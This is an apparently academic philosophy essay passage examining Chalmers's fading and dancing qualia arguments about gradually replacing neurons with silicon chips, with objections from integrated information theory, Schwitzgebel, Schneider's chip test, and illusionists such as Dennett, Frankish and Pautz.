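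A clear case of fading requires replacing the neurons with software. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Murray Shanahan imagines tiny robots in the brain that send each neuron's incoming signals to an outside computer, which works out the response and sends it back. Once the computer is simulating two connected neurons, it simulates their connection as well. The brain's physical feedback loops disappear one by one, and Shanahan infers that Φ gradually falls almost to zero.

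The fall need not be smooth. Suppose a patient's whole cortex starts with a φ of 10, and a large untouched region at the back has a φ of 8 on its own. Replacements elsewhere slowly lower the φ of the whole cortex. At 8.01 the whole cortex is still the complex, but at 7.99 the region at the back has the higher φ and becomes the complex instead, so everything outside it drops out of the patient's experience at once. The boundary of the conscious system jumps even though neither φ value does. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, reports a case from Schwitzgebel that relies on the same rule. If a tiny organism became part of your brain and the combination had a higher φ, the brain alone would immediately stop being conscious.

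### Twin Tononi

Shanahan tests integrated information theory on its founder, Giulio Tononi. He imagines that someone secretly moves Tononi's brain into software, creating a twin who goes on defending the theory. Then somebody shows the twin a scan of his inactive neurons. He can reject the scan, conclude that he isn't conscious, or give up the theory. Tononi has written with Koch that his own consciousness is the one thing he is absolutely certain of, so Shanahan expects the twin to give up the theory. The real Tononi would have to say that the twin was wrong. This is awkward but a weak objection, because an unconscious twin would say exactly the same things as a conscious one.

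In the next version, somebody tortures the twin and then switches the original neurons back on. The theory implies that nobody suffered, although Tononi now seems to remember agony. Shanahan imagines offering him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memories wiped before the original neurons are switched back on. Someone who fully believes the theory should accept, but Shanahan thinks nobody would. However, people can have good reason to refuse even if they think the theory is probably true. Someone who is 95% sure of it still faces a 5% chance of real torture, and $10,000 is too little to compensate for that risk.

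His last objection is better. A machine that measured its own Φ could correctly report a drop, but human brains don't measure theirs. When Tononi says he is certain he is conscious, matching chains of causes produce his words and the twin's, and a high Φ plays no part in either. It is therefore unclear why we should trust Tononi and not the twin.

A defender could reply that Tononi's experience is the causal structure of his brain, and that this structure produces his words, while something else produces the same words in his twin. Similarly, an ordinary person can know there is a table in front of her because the table causes her belief, even though a brain in a vat would believe the same thing. This comparison shows how Tononi could have knowledge that his twin lacks, but not how he could be absolutely certain.

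Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, develop this point into what they call the paradox of certainty. Integrated information theory starts from the certainty that one's own experience exists. But if the theory is true, a rational subject can be entirely wrong about its experience, so none of us can be certain about our own, and the theory loses its starting point. The paradox is serious for anyone who insists on certainty. A theorist could escape it by starting from the weaker claim that we have very good reason to believe in our experience, but would still need to explain what that reason is. Moon and Pae complain that the theory does not explain how subjects come to know about their experience.

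Cerullo also uses the replacement series against the theory, but his subject, unlike Chalmers's, is aware that her experience is fading, though she can't report it or act on it. Like Searle's patient, she has beliefs that nothing in her brain's functioning reflects, and a supporter of the theory doesn't have to accept that she could exist. Cerullo also says that the mixture of neurons and tiny robots would have a Φ of zero. That may be right at the end of the series, but a half-replaced brain still has billions of neurons with feedback between them.

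Marshall and colleagues accept that function and experience can vary independently, but add that there are reasons to think evolutionary pressure links the two in humans. Such pressure could explain why human brains have a high Φ, if integrated brains are good at the things animals need to do. It doesn't explain why human beliefs about experience are accurate, because selection would have favoured the same beliefs in a creature with a low Φ, as long as it behaved the same way.

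Strong evidence for integrated information theory would be evidence that experience can fade unnoticed, whatever our intuitions about Joe. The theory has some successes. Marshall and colleagues point to a clinical measure it inspired, which uses the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse to distinguish conscious from unconscious patients. They also mention the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but apparently isn't needed for consciousness. According to the theory, this is because its parts are too loosely connected.

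Cerullo is unimpressed by successes like the second, because a rival theory he made up, on which consciousness is information travelling in loops, makes the same prediction about the cerebellum. Marshall and colleagues also acknowledge that computing φ exactly is infeasible for large networks. So the claim that Φ would fall during the operation rests on toy systems and general reasoning, which is too little to overturn the introspection premise for someone who finds that premise plausible.

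### Less experience of the same quality

On Bostrom's proposal, Joe's experience is as vivid as Dave's, but there is less of it. The proposal is attractive because Joe makes no mistake about his experience. If ten people have the same headache, none of them feels it ten times as badly, so none of them could tell from the pain how many people have it. Similarly, Joe could have half as much headache experience as Dave and still be right that his head throbs.

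Bostrom also has a possible answer to Mogensen's worry that a vivid experience would still stop suddenly at the last step. If the quantity of experience is proportional to the number of neurons, the last of 10^11 neurons supports only a hundred-billionth of Dave's experience, so very little disappears with it. But this answer works only if it makes sense for a single subject to have a fraction of an experience. In a crowd, the quantity of pain is the number of people in pain, which can clearly fall by one. It is much less clear what it would mean for one person to have 0.3 of a headache that hurts him just as much as a whole one.

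### Losing experience piece by piece

In his 2009 partial-brain argument, Mallah describes another alternative to dimming. Though he is a functionalist, he suggests that a determined opponent of functionalism could say that only the living part of Joe's brain gives rise to experience. As Joe loses neurons, he would then lose pieces of his experience one after another, while the remaining pieces stayed as bright as ever. He might see the red shirts vividly but hear nothing of the crowd.

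Joe wouldn't notice the gap. The chips send his remaining neurons the same signals that the surgeons in Mallah's thought experiment send to a partial brain. One such partial brain adds only the first digits of two numbers and doesn't notice anything missing. Mallah thinks we find this hard to accept because we imagine a single inner observer who sees all of experience and would notice a gap. If the brain has no such observer, a gap can go unnoticed.

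Whether Joe is mistaken depends on the order in which the surgeons replace his neurons. Suppose that living neurons are also necessary for beliefs, and that the surgeons replace the neurons for hearing together with those that support beliefs about hearing. Then Joe has no belief about hearing the crowd that could be mistaken. If they replace only the neurons for hearing, he sincerely believes that he hears a roar, although he hears nothing. The surgeons can choose either order, so this proposal doesn't rule out massive mistakes. Mogensen's holism, on which the parts of an experience persist or disappear together, was meant to prevent this result.

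Mallah accepts that the person would be mistaken about their own experience, and takes the partial brain to show that such mistakes are possible. Chalmers could reply that a brain with its visual system missing is hardly a rational subject in good working order, so the introspection premise doesn't apply to it. But Joe's living neurons do the same things as the partial brain's. Joe is better off only if the chips contribute to his experience, which an opponent of functionalism denies. The partial brain therefore can't show that Joe's experience fades, though it gives a fairly clear picture of how a thinking subject could lose most of its experience without finding out.

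Zuboff would describe the partial brain differently. He imagines replacing the visual cortex with an empty shell whose random impulses happen to match those the cortex would have sent. In Zuboff's view, the person still sees everything, because vision consists in the effects on the rest of the brain. On Mallah's account of a brain that has lost its visual system, she sees nothing but believes she sees. The two could disagree about whether she sees even if they agreed about every impulse in her brain and every word she says.

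## Does failing to notice a change show that there was none?

Zuboff and Mallah can disagree about what the patient sees because she says the same thing either way. Like her, everyone in the replacement series would report that nothing had changed. How strongly their reports support that conclusion depends on how likely they would be to notice a change in their experience.

### Ten shades of red

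Suppose that shades of red numbered 1 to 10 run from dark to bright in equal steps, and that a woman can tell two of them apart only if they differ by at least three steps. Shade 1 looks the same to her as shades 2 and 3, but she can tell it from shade 4, and easily from shade 10.

Suppose a neighbour secretly repaints a woman's front door every night, each time one shade darker, and she can only see a difference of three shades or more. If she compares the door each morning with the day before, she never notices a change, because the difference is always one shade. By the tenth day the door is nine shades darker, three times the smallest difference she can see. If she had kept a card painted in the first day's shade and held it against the door each morning, she would have noticed the change on the fourth day.

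When the change is in her experience, she has no card to compare it with, only her memory. To notice the change, she would have to remember the first shade as it was while her present experience moved away from it. But in the replacement series, the surgeons also replace the neurons that support memory. If remembered colours change along with seen ones, then on the tenth day she sees shade 10 and remembers having seen shade 10 all along. She notices nothing even if her memory lags two steps behind.

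A perfect memory of shade 1 would not help her either. The chips keep every part of the brain responding as it did before, so if comparing the remembered colour with the present one used to produce the judgement "same", it still does. Her experience could go from red to blue in a single step without her reporting it. People miss the repainting of a door because the steps are small, but in the replacement series the size of the steps does not affect what anyone reports.

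Some gradual changes are easy to notice. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Andrew Lee describes "smooth" experiences, such as hearing a pitch rise steadily. The listener hears it rising, even if she could not tell any two neighbouring pitches apart. Lee argues that introspection leaves open whether such an experience is continuous, with further values between any two, or discrete, with a next value after each one. A discrete experience can be smooth if it skips no values. One that runs through values 1, 2, 3 and 4 is smooth if nothing lies between them, whereas one that runs through 1, 3, 5 and 7 has gaps. If Lee is right, someone can attend closely to a change and be fully aware of it without knowing whether it happened in tiny jumps. We therefore shouldn't expect introspection to reveal what a single replacement does. But a listener who hears a pitch rise over five seconds might well miss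 the same rise over five hours, because she would have to remember how it began.

### What a report of no change is worth

A doctor thinks there is an even chance that a pill has cured a patient's headache. The patient is 99% likely to say the headache has gone if it has, and 5% likely to say so if it hasn't. If he says it has gone, the doctor can be about 95% sure that the pill worked (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.05)).

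The same rule applies to the replacement series:

P(faded | report) / P(not faded | report) = P(faded) / P(not faded) × P(report | faded) / P(report | not faded)

Here "report" means that the patient says nothing has changed. If the chips work as described, she will say this whether or not her experience has faded, so the last fraction is 1 ÷ 1. Someone who started out thinking there was an even chance of fading should still think so afterwards. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) makes the same point without numbers and concludes that gradual replacement may be a situation where we should expect self-reports to fail.

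Chalmers's argument relies on the introspection premise, which makes fading improbable from the start. He does not treat the patient's report as new evidence, because he knows in advance what the patient will say. In the formula, the premise lowers P(faded) and does not change the last fraction. Whether the argument persuades someone therefore depends on whether they have reason to accept the premise for a half-silicon brain.

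### The people the argument is for

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, thinks that the people Chalmers wants to persuade have no such reason. The argument is for people who suspect that a silicon isomorph might be unconscious. They don't take Robot's word that it has vivid experiences, because if they did, they would not need an argument.

But some of the systems in the middle of the series are very similar to others whose word these people already doubt. Suppose they think that if Robot is unconscious, a system with 60 billion chips would be too, but they are unsure about one with 59 billion. Both systems say they see bright red. If these people discount what the first one says, it is unclear why they should believe the second. They could start with Dave, whom everyone trusts, and extend that trust along the series towards Robot, or start with Robot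 and extend their distrust towards Dave. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the set-up that favours either direction.

Some philosophers hold that introspection can never be mistaken, because a process counts as introspection only if it picks out a real experience. This view doesn't rescue the argument, because it implies that Robot merely produces the same words without introspecting, and it leaves open whether the systems in the middle introspect or do what Robot does.

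Schwitzgebel also explains how the error would arise. Suppose, as an oversimplification, that the brain has an introspection module, which checks the visual areas for an experience of red and forms a judgement from the signals that come back. Surgeons replace the visual areas with silicon and leave the module alone. It still receives exactly the signals it would have received from neurons, so if silicon supports no experience of red, the module wrongly judges that there is one. A more realistic account of introspection would be more complicated, but the signals would still be the same.

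Chalmers can answer that he has a reason to treat Joe differently from Robot. Robot, if unconscious, has no experience to be wrong about, whereas Joe is a conscious subject, and conscious subjects are generally right about their own experience. The difference is real, but a doubter can still ask why the generalisation should cover subjects whose visual areas no longer produce what their introspection is supposed to detect. Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant to treat every system in the series as conscious and accurate, but the people he has in mind suspect that nature may be inelegant here.

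The objection shows that a doubter can consistently remain unconvinced, but it does not show that the introspection premise is false. Someone with no prior view about silicon who found the premise plausible for every kind of conscious subject could still be persuaded. Schwitzgebel doesn't dispute the conclusion, since he argues from the case of alien species that consciousness probably doesn't require our particular biology.

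### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) proposes something like the replacement as an experiment. She imagines a patient in 2045 who goes to a company called I,Brain to upgrade her ageing brain. The patient stays awake while surgeons replace a part of her brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a microchip. If she loses part of her visual field, she will probably notice, and this would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong material. If engineers tried for years and never made a chip that avoided such losses, Schneider thinks we should perhaps conclude that the material cannot give rise to consciousness.

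Unlike Chalmers's thought experiment, this test could come out either way. Schneider doesn't think that silicon chips will ever match the brain at the smallest scale, so a chip might perform most of a brain region's functions and still cause a loss that the patient reports. She is also cautious about a good result, saying in Big Think's *Artificial You* that if the chips work, machines built from them could be conscious and we would need to test them very carefully.

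Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, raise what they call an audience problem for Schneider's test. Schneider wants a test because she distrusts what a wholly silicon person says about her consciousness, but she trusts the same person's reports after each small replacement. The test is unnecessary for people who are optimistic about silicon and gives sceptics no good reason to believe its result. Udell and Schwitzgebel add that making the replacements gradually doesn't protect against error, since it is sometimes easier to fall into a mistake in small steps than all at once.

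In their example, a chip takes over the work of a brain region that normally supports the feeling of thirst, and sends the usual signals to the rest of the brain. The patient checks carefully and reports that she still feels thirsty. Her report shows that the chip sends the right signals, which is what the engineers were trying to achieve anyway.

Schneider allows that someone could build "sham" chips, designed to deceive the patient, but considers this difficult and unlikely. The thirst example doesn't require deception. If honest engineers keep adjusting a chip until patients stop complaining, they will eliminate the complaints whether or not it supports experience. The better the engineers are at this, the weaker the patients' satisfaction is as evidence that the chip supports experience.

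Failures are more informative, though not quite in the way Schneider suggests. If a patient says that the left half of her visual field has gone, we have good reason to believe her. But for her brain to produce different words, the chip must be sending different signals, and the fault could lie in those signals rather than in the material. Schneider requires many years of failure, which makes a simple engineering mistake less likely. Even so, the failures might show only that silicon cannot do the region's job, as Cao and Godfrey-Smith would expect, and not that silicon doing the job would feel nothing.

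Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a use for the test. A brain copied all at once might behave normally even if its internal organisation were quite different, with few feedback loops, for example. Replacing and checking one region at a time would make such differences easier to find. The test would then check the copy's organisation, which would matter to people who think the right kind of organisation is enough for consciousness.

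### Red and blue at the flick of a switch

If Joe's experience fades over billions of small steps, we might not be surprised that he doesn't notice. Chalmers devised the Dancing Qualia Argument to rule out inverted colours, a possibility that the fading argument leaves open. The change in Dancing Qualia is large, sudden and repeated, and it happens while the subject is paying attention, so gradualness can't explain a failure to notice it.

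Suppose that Chalmers sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue. Between them are systems with 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of the brain replaced. Red and blue are so different that ten changes, each too small to notice, could not lead from one to the other. So two systems somewhere in the series must differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, suppose these two are Chalmers, who sees red, and Bill, who sees blue.

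Surgeons now build a copy of the silicon circuit that makes Bill different and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup. A switch connects either the neural circuit or the silicon one to the rest of the brain. While the neural circuit is connected, he sees red. When the surgeons flip the switch, he in effect becomes Bill and sees blue. If they flip it back and forth, his experience alternates between red and blue.

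Yet he doesn't react, because the two circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way. He never looks startled, remarks on the apple or loses his train of thought. Nor can he silently believe that the colours are changing, for the same reason that Joe cannot secretly know that his experience has faded. Chalmers thinks it absurd that someone could look straight at an apple as it went from red to blue and back and have no way of noticing, so he concludes that the silicon circuit must produce red too. The same argument applies to silicon that produces only faint experience, since the apple would then alternate between vivid and pale.

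The switch replaces only a tenth of the brain because, if it replaced half, one could say that each flip created a new person, who could not be expected to notice a change from someone else's experience. But smaller replacements can each cause a change too mild to notice. On the scale used for the front door, ten changes of less than three steps each add up to less than thirty steps. The argument therefore applies to any difference of thirty steps or more, which presumably includes the difference between red and blue, but it may not apply to the nine steps from shade 1 to shade 10. Chalmers replies that colour experience probably depends on a small part of the brain. If so, surgeons could switch that whole part at once, and even a difference of three steps would be large enough for the argument.

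Chalmers also says that someone could in principle perform the experiment, and that the subject's report of a constant red would be evidence that is hard to dispute seriously. This overstates the report's value, because the subject would report the same thing even if the colours she experienced were changing. By the formula above, then, the report should change nobody's mind. The argument has to rest on the principle that a rational, attentive person can notice a significant change in her experience.

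### A change in experience without an experience of change

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, object that this principle runs together two different things. Someone's experience can change without her experiencing a change. If she sees red at noon and blue a moment later, her experience has changed, but she experiences the change only if she is somehow aware of the red as well as the blue.

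The subject, Bob, is CarboBob when his own visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon copy is connected. CarboBob sees a red apple, and after the switch SiliBob sees it as blue. Chalmers holds that experiences are not themselves physical states, so the brain cannot store the red experience itself. According to van Heuveln and colleagues, Bob has to reconstruct it, using some of the same mechanisms in the visual cortex that he uses for seeing. SiliBob does this with the silicon cortex, so he remembers the apple as blue. To him the apple has never changed colour, and he is right that he isn't experiencing a change.

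Bob's case is like that of the woman with the repainted door, except that her memory changes in nine steps over ten days and his changes from red to blue in an instant. The reply works if remembered colours depend on the circuit that the surgeons switch. But if part of Bob's memory of red were stored elsewhere in his brain, he would have a blue experience and a red memory together and still judge that they matched, which is as strange as anything in Chalmers's story.

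Van Heuveln and colleagues have another argument, which does not depend on where memory is. Suppose the surgeons replace Bob's whole brain with a silicon copy and destroy the original in the same instant. The new brain is just as it would have been if no earlier brain had existed. SiliBob could have come into existence at that moment, with all his apparent memories, so he would feel no jolt from the change. They think the same is true of switching one circuit.

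A defender could answer that we perceive some changes without relying on memory. For example, someone hears a pitch rise or sees a light flicker within what seems to be a single moment. Suppose the physical basis of such an experience is a process lasting a fraction of a second. If the surgeons flip the switch halfway through, that process is part neural and part silicon, unlike anything in a brain that has always been silicon. Van Heuveln and colleagues make the natural assumption that the state of the brain after the switch determines what Bob experiences, but a defender need not accept it.

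Schwitzgebel doubts the principle for a simpler reason, which is that people miss large changes all the time. In experiments on change blindness, a brief interruption hides the moment when something in view changes, and many people don't notice the change. Some don't notice even when a different person replaces the one they were talking to. If they experienced the scene in rich detail, much of their experience changed without their realising.

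These failures make it less absurd that Chalmers could miss a change from red to blue. But someone who has missed a change in a picture sees it at once when a friend points to the right place, whereas Chalmers could stare at the apple, knowing exactly what the surgeons were doing, and still be unable to find the change. There is also a dispute about whether people experience details they aren't attending to. If they don't, some cases of change blindness involve no unnoticed change in experience.

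Schwitzgebel's comparison with sight fits better. He can rely on his eyes when he looks at a green tree fifty feet away in good light. Now suppose that someone replaces it with a red tree and adds a device that turns all the red light from the tree green. He will judge that the tree is green, and nobody would call this an astonishing failure of vision. The silicon circuit does the same to introspection, since it sends the rest of the brain whatever a circuit experiencing red would have sent. The comparison persuades only if introspection works by receiving signals from an experience, as sight receives light from a tree. If the experience is part of the judgement about it, there is no signal between them for a device to alter.

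### Would the subject really notice nothing?

Aides instead objects that the switching itself could cause a noticeable change. If there is some randomness in how the brain works, a neural circuit and a silicon circuit may start in the same state, but their states will diverge, and switching between them could produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. Aides compares this to a program that makes a slightly different video each time it runs. A viewer might be unable to tell two of the videos apart but could easily see that something was wrong with a third that alternated between their frames.

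If so, the subject might notice the switching after all. But he would be noticing jumps between two signals that no longer matched, which he would notice just as well if both circuits were made of neurons. His surprise would not be evidence about whether silicon produces blue. The surgeons can also avoid the problem by copying the active circuit's state into the other circuit at each switch. The new circuit then carries on as the old one might have, with the same probabilities, so the rest of the brain has nothing unusual to detect. Aides shows that Chalmers described the switch too casually, but the argument still stands with this step added.

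Chalmers first ranked the dancing argument above the fading one because it is so hard to accept that anyone could miss such a striking change. He now prefers the fading argument, and one reason to prefer it is that the objections from memory and change blindness don't apply to it. Bob has to compare what he sees now with what he saw a moment ago, and he can get that comparison wrong, whereas Joe is wrong about the colours he is seeing now and doesn't have to compare anything. Schwitzgebel's doubts about introspection, however, apply to both arguments.

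### Could it be happening now?

Chalmers's best reply to all of these critics is that their position is hard to limit to the switch. Evolution has kept the brain's functioning stable while its molecules change, because an animal's survival depends on that functioning, but there was no selection pressure to keep constant any feature that makes no difference to functioning. If experience depends on such features, and people cannot notice when it changes, then everyone's experience of colour may be changing all the time. We ordinarily dismiss this idea because we assume that we would notice, but someone who gives up that assumption to explain the switch cannot use it here.

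A supporter of a biological view can answer that ordinary changes differ in kind from replacing neurons with chips. A neuron that replaces its molecules with others of the same type is still a neuron and still converts electrical signals into chemical ones. If experience depends on that conversion, it stays steady through molecular turnover but not through the replacement of neurons with chips. Chalmers says that functional organisation is the only principled place to draw a line, but drawing it at this conversion is not obviously arbitrary.

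On this answer, however, the biological theorist's belief that her colours are steady rests on a theory about what experience depends on, not on her being able to notice a change. Scientists can test such a theory only by relying at some point on people's reports of their experience, and those reports would be the same if the colours were changing.

A reader commenting on Mogensen's paper raises the same worry about a simulated brain. If introspection responds only to causal structure, a biological brain and its simulation form the same beliefs about their experience for the same reasons. It would be a surprising coincidence if those beliefs were true in the brain and false in the simulation. The biological brain's introspection gives it no better reason to believe it is conscious than the simulation has.

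One can reply that people are entitled to trust introspection without first proving it reliable. They are likewise entitled to trust their eyes about a tree's colour without first proving that nobody has put a colour-changing device in front of it, though they lose that entitlement when they learn that somebody has. An ordinary person can therefore trust her own experience of red, while a patient who knows that she has a silicon visual cortex has a particular reason for doubt. This position is consistent, and it allows doubt about the patient's introspection without requiring doubt about everyone's. But the patient's reason for doubt is only as strong as the case for thinking that the material matters to consciousness, and her failure to notice a change doesn't count for or against that case.

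## What if there are no phenomenal properties to preserve?

The replies so far assume that Dave has phenomenal properties, such as the felt redness of the uniforms and the felt throb of his headache. We can ask whether those properties stop, fade or survive the operation only if he has them to begin with. The most radical response is that he never had any. On this view, the surgeons only need to preserve what his brain does, and the chips preserve that by design.

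### Denying qualia, explaining them away, and declining to comment

Dennett (1988) says in *Quining Qualia* that "there simply are no qualia at all". He accepts that people have conscious experiences and that these experiences have properties, but he denies that these properties are special in the ways philosophers have traditionally claimed. Qualia are supposed to be impossible to describe fully to anyone else, intrinsic (not dependent on relations to anything else), private, and directly known to the person who has them.

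Dennett imagines watching someone eagerly eat cauliflower, whose smell makes him slightly sick. It is natural to think that cauliflower must taste different to her. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to assume that this taste is separate from how it affects what she believes and does. Fading Qualia needs the same assumption. Joe believes and does everything Dave would, so his headache can be weaker than Dave's only if its painfulness is separate from those beliefs and actions.

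Dennett also imagines waking up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow. Surgeons may have reversed the signals in the optic nerve, which would presumably have inverted your qualia. Or they may have reversed the links to memory instead, so that your qualia are the same but you compare them wrongly with yesterday's. You can't tell which operation you had. A realist can answer that there is still a fact about whether your qualia changed, even if you can't discover it. The case therefore supports doubts about introspection more directly than it supports the claim that there are no qualia. But Dennett also wants to shift the burden of proof. He compares qualia to the life force that biologists once believed in, which nobody today may invoke without defending it.

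Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, focuses on explaining why people believe in phenomenal properties. He compares consciousness to a case where someone seems to move objects by thought alone. We could accept the power and revise physics, look for a known force that explains it, or treat it as a trick and work out how it is done. Frankish takes the last approach to consciousness. He thinks introspection gives us a partial and distorted view of complicated brain states, so we take them to have simple felt qualities. He calls the physical properties that we mistake for these qualities quasi-phenomenal. To illustrate the mistake, he uses Nicholas Humphrey's example of an ungainly object that looks like an impossible solid triangle from exactly the right angle.

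Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, agrees that nobody should assert that there are phenomenal properties, but he thinks the phrase has too little content for anyone to deny them either. Philosophers explain "phenomenal" as "qualitative", "feely" or "what-it's-like", and then explain each of these terms by the others. A realist can at least tell you to look inward and notice properties like *that*, but an illusionist can't, because he thinks there are no such properties to point to.

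Mandik also doubts that there is an illusion to explain. Two equal lines can look unequal to almost anyone, but he doubts that people who have never studied philosophy look inward while seeing something green and find a property that seems magical or contrary to the laws of nature. His position, qualia quietism, is to say nothing for or against phenomenal properties.

Mandik is right that the definitions are circular, but people learn many words from examples. The contrast between someone biting into a lemon and someone under general anaesthetic gives "conscious" some content. Mandik can accept the contrast and say that it is entirely functional, since the two people's brains are doing very different things. The examples don't settle whether the two people also differ in some non-functional way. The blog post *Qualifying Qualia* continues the dispute, using ideas from Kant to defend a kind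 of realism that Mandik considers circular and empty.

In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) makes a stronger claim than Mandik, arguing that four forms of realism are all incoherent. The forms differ over whether we can be wrong about our experiences and whether consciousness requires both an experience and a representation of it. If he is right, it is impossible for Dave to have vivid phenomenal properties or for Joe to have faded ones.

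### What happens to the premises

Illusionism's effect on the Fading Qualia Argument depends on what "conscious" means. Illusionists say that nobody is conscious in the phenomenal sense. A system is conscious in a functional sense if its states play the kind of role that Dave's experiences play, such as guiding his actions and leading him to say that his head hurts. Illusionists agree that Dave is conscious in this sense.

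| Claim in the argument | Phenomenal sense | Functional sense |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is not conscious (the supposition) | True, and true of Dave too | False |
| A replacement series connects Dave to Robot | Still open | Still open |
| Dave has rich experience, which must stop or fade | False, because he has none | He has it, but it neither stops nor fades |
| Experience does not stop suddenly | True, because there is none to stop | True, because the functioning is constant |
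| If experience fades, Joe is badly wrong about it | Never applies | Never applies |
| Rational, attentive, conscious subjects are not massively mistaken about their experience | True only because there are no such subjects | Largely true of what their experiences do |
| Robot is conscious | False | True |

Mandik would decline to fill in the middle column and could accept the one on the right.

Chalmers found it hard to believe that a sane, attentive person could be as wrong about his experience as Joe is. According to illusionists, everyone who believes in phenomenal properties makes this kind of mistake. On their view, Joe is wrong to think that his headache has a felt awfulness, but Dave and Robot are wrong in the same way and to the same extent. The operation neither causes the mistake nor makes it worse, so the introspection premise holds in the phenomenal sense, but only technically.

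The whole set of functional states stays the same along the series. Joe can tell the same shades apart as Dave, also wants an aspirin, and is just as ready to say that he is conscious. He presumably believes it too. Frankish suggests that the content of a thought about phenomenal properties may depend on its role in the mind, including its links to other thoughts, to sensory states and to behaviour. If so, Robot has the same false belief about its headache that Dave has about his, so the operation preserves the illusion.

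The General Argument does worse. In the phenomenal sense, its first premise is false because the system at the start is not conscious, and its tolerance premise is only trivially true because no system is conscious. In the functional sense, the first premise is true, but the tolerance premise can't be wholly true, since small changes can add up to a complete loss of function, as when a patient receives an anaesthetic one molecule at a time. An illusionist still has to say when functional consciousness ends in such a series, as Schwitzgebel pointed out about "quasi-consciousness". But a blurred boundary is easier to accept here than in the phenomenal case, because how a system functions can be a matter of degree.

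### Has the argument failed or succeeded?

If there are no phenomenal properties, Chalmers's conclusion is false when read literally, because Robot has none. But this doesn't help anyone who hoped to show that Dave has something Robot lacks, since Dave has none either.

Since a zombie lacks only phenomenal consciousness, illusionists have to say that we are all zombies in this technical sense. Frankish denies that this makes our inner lives dark or empty. He thinks having an inner life consists in being introspectively aware of one's own states in a way that makes them seem rich in phenomenal properties. A zombie would have the same introspective mechanisms as we do, so it would have an inner life too. By the same reasoning, Robot has an inner life in the only sense in which Dave has one.

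Illusionists therefore reach something close to organisational invariance. If experience is a matter of function, then systems with the same function have the same experience. Illusionists don't need the Fading Qualia Argument's comparison of sudden and gradual loss to reach this conclusion, though they don't consider the argument mistaken.

This doesn't commit illusionists to saying that a computer would be conscious. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) uses "functional" for anything defined by what it does, and allows that the fine details of neurons may matter because of their effects. An illusionist can therefore share Godfrey-Smith's doubt that chips could do everything neurons do. She can also doubt that a man with billions of slips of paper has everything that matters in a brain, as long as she can name something the brain does that the man and his slips don't.

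An illusionist could say that Robot lacks Dave's quasi-phenomenal properties, if she defines these by the particular physical states that produce the illusion in human beings. But she would still hold that neurons and chips are two ways of producing the same illusion, while for a realist with a biological view, the difference between them might be the difference between agony and no experience.

### Would we believe in experience anyway?

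One of the main arguments for illusionism starts from the point that Dave and Robot have the same beliefs for the same reasons. Frankish takes the argument from Chalmers, who acknowledges its force but does not accept it. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, their belief is no longer much evidence that UFOs exist. By the same reasoning, if we can fully explain why people believe their experiences have phenomenal properties without mentioning any such properties, that belief is no longer much evidence that the properties exist.

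1. Processes in Dave's brain fully explain why he believes that he has phenomenal properties.
2. The explanation does not depend on his having them, so he would hold the belief either way.
3. If someone would hold a belief whether or not it was true, then it is a coincidence if the belief is true.
4. We should not accept that our beliefs about experience are true by coincidence.
5. So we should not accept that Dave has phenomenal properties.

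This is a debunking argument, because it undermines a belief by explaining where the belief came from. The replacement series illustrates step 2, since if Robot feels nothing, it holds the belief without having the experience.

Functionalists can use the first steps against biological views, which seem to make Dave right and Robot wrong by luck. Functionalists avoid this by saying that both are right, and illusionists by saying that both are wrong.

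A functionalist who thinks experience is something over and above functioning must still explain a coincidence. Even if Robot is conscious, its experience plays no part in explaining its belief that it is conscious. The laws of nature happen to give experience to exactly the systems that would have believed they had it anyway.

Pautz (2020) sharpens this worry in *Consciousness and Coincidence*. Suppose the laws gave everyone the same dull, lukewarm feeling all over, whatever their brains were doing. If experience has no effect on behaviour, people would still praise the wine and complain about headaches. Or suppose that oranges tasted to everyone the way rotten meat tastes to us. People would still eat them eagerly and call them delicious. Pautz asks why the actual laws match pleasant experiences with seeking and unpleasant ones with avoiding.

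Pautz thinks the problem arises for anyone who believes that experiences are distinct from physical and functional states, that experiences by their nature give us reasons to believe or want things, and that nothing outside the physical world affects what happens in it. Making the laws necessary doesn't help, because the match between experiences and behaviour would still be unexplained.

Realists can resist the debunking argument at several points, including step 1. If Dave's belief about his experience partly consists of the experience, as Chalmers holds, then a functional description of his brain processing doesn't fully explain the belief, and step 1 is false. But Dave's words, and his readiness to say them, don't contain any experience, so it still seems a coincidence that his words are true.

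Chalmers also says that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, so a belief about an experience can be justified even if the experience didn't cause it. Frankish replies that this kind of acquaintance couldn't have any psychological effects. To think or talk about an experience, a person has to form a mental representation of it, and representations can be wrong. Any certainty that acquaintance provides therefore wouldn't extend to what the person thinks or says about the experience.

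A biological theorist can give a better answer by identifying Dave's headache with a state of his neurons. If that state causes his belief, then the full explanation of his belief includes the headache, under another description. Pautz, who develops this view, says that a different state plays the same role in a silicon copy, and he calls it an "ersatz-experience". He compares it to the stuff on an imaginary planet that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants are right about the stuff they call "water", just as we are about ours. Similarly, Dave has true beliefs about his experiences and Robot has true beliefs about its ersatz ones, so neither of them depends on a miracle.

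But Pautz thinks that people who accept this view should probably also accept that Dave's states are no better than Robot's, in value or in the knowledge they provide, because the physical difference between them is trivial. Most biological theorists would find that hard to accept, because they wanted to say that Robot is missing something important. On Pautz's version, Robot has no pain but has an ersatz pain that is just as bad, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about the difference.

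### More certain than any argument

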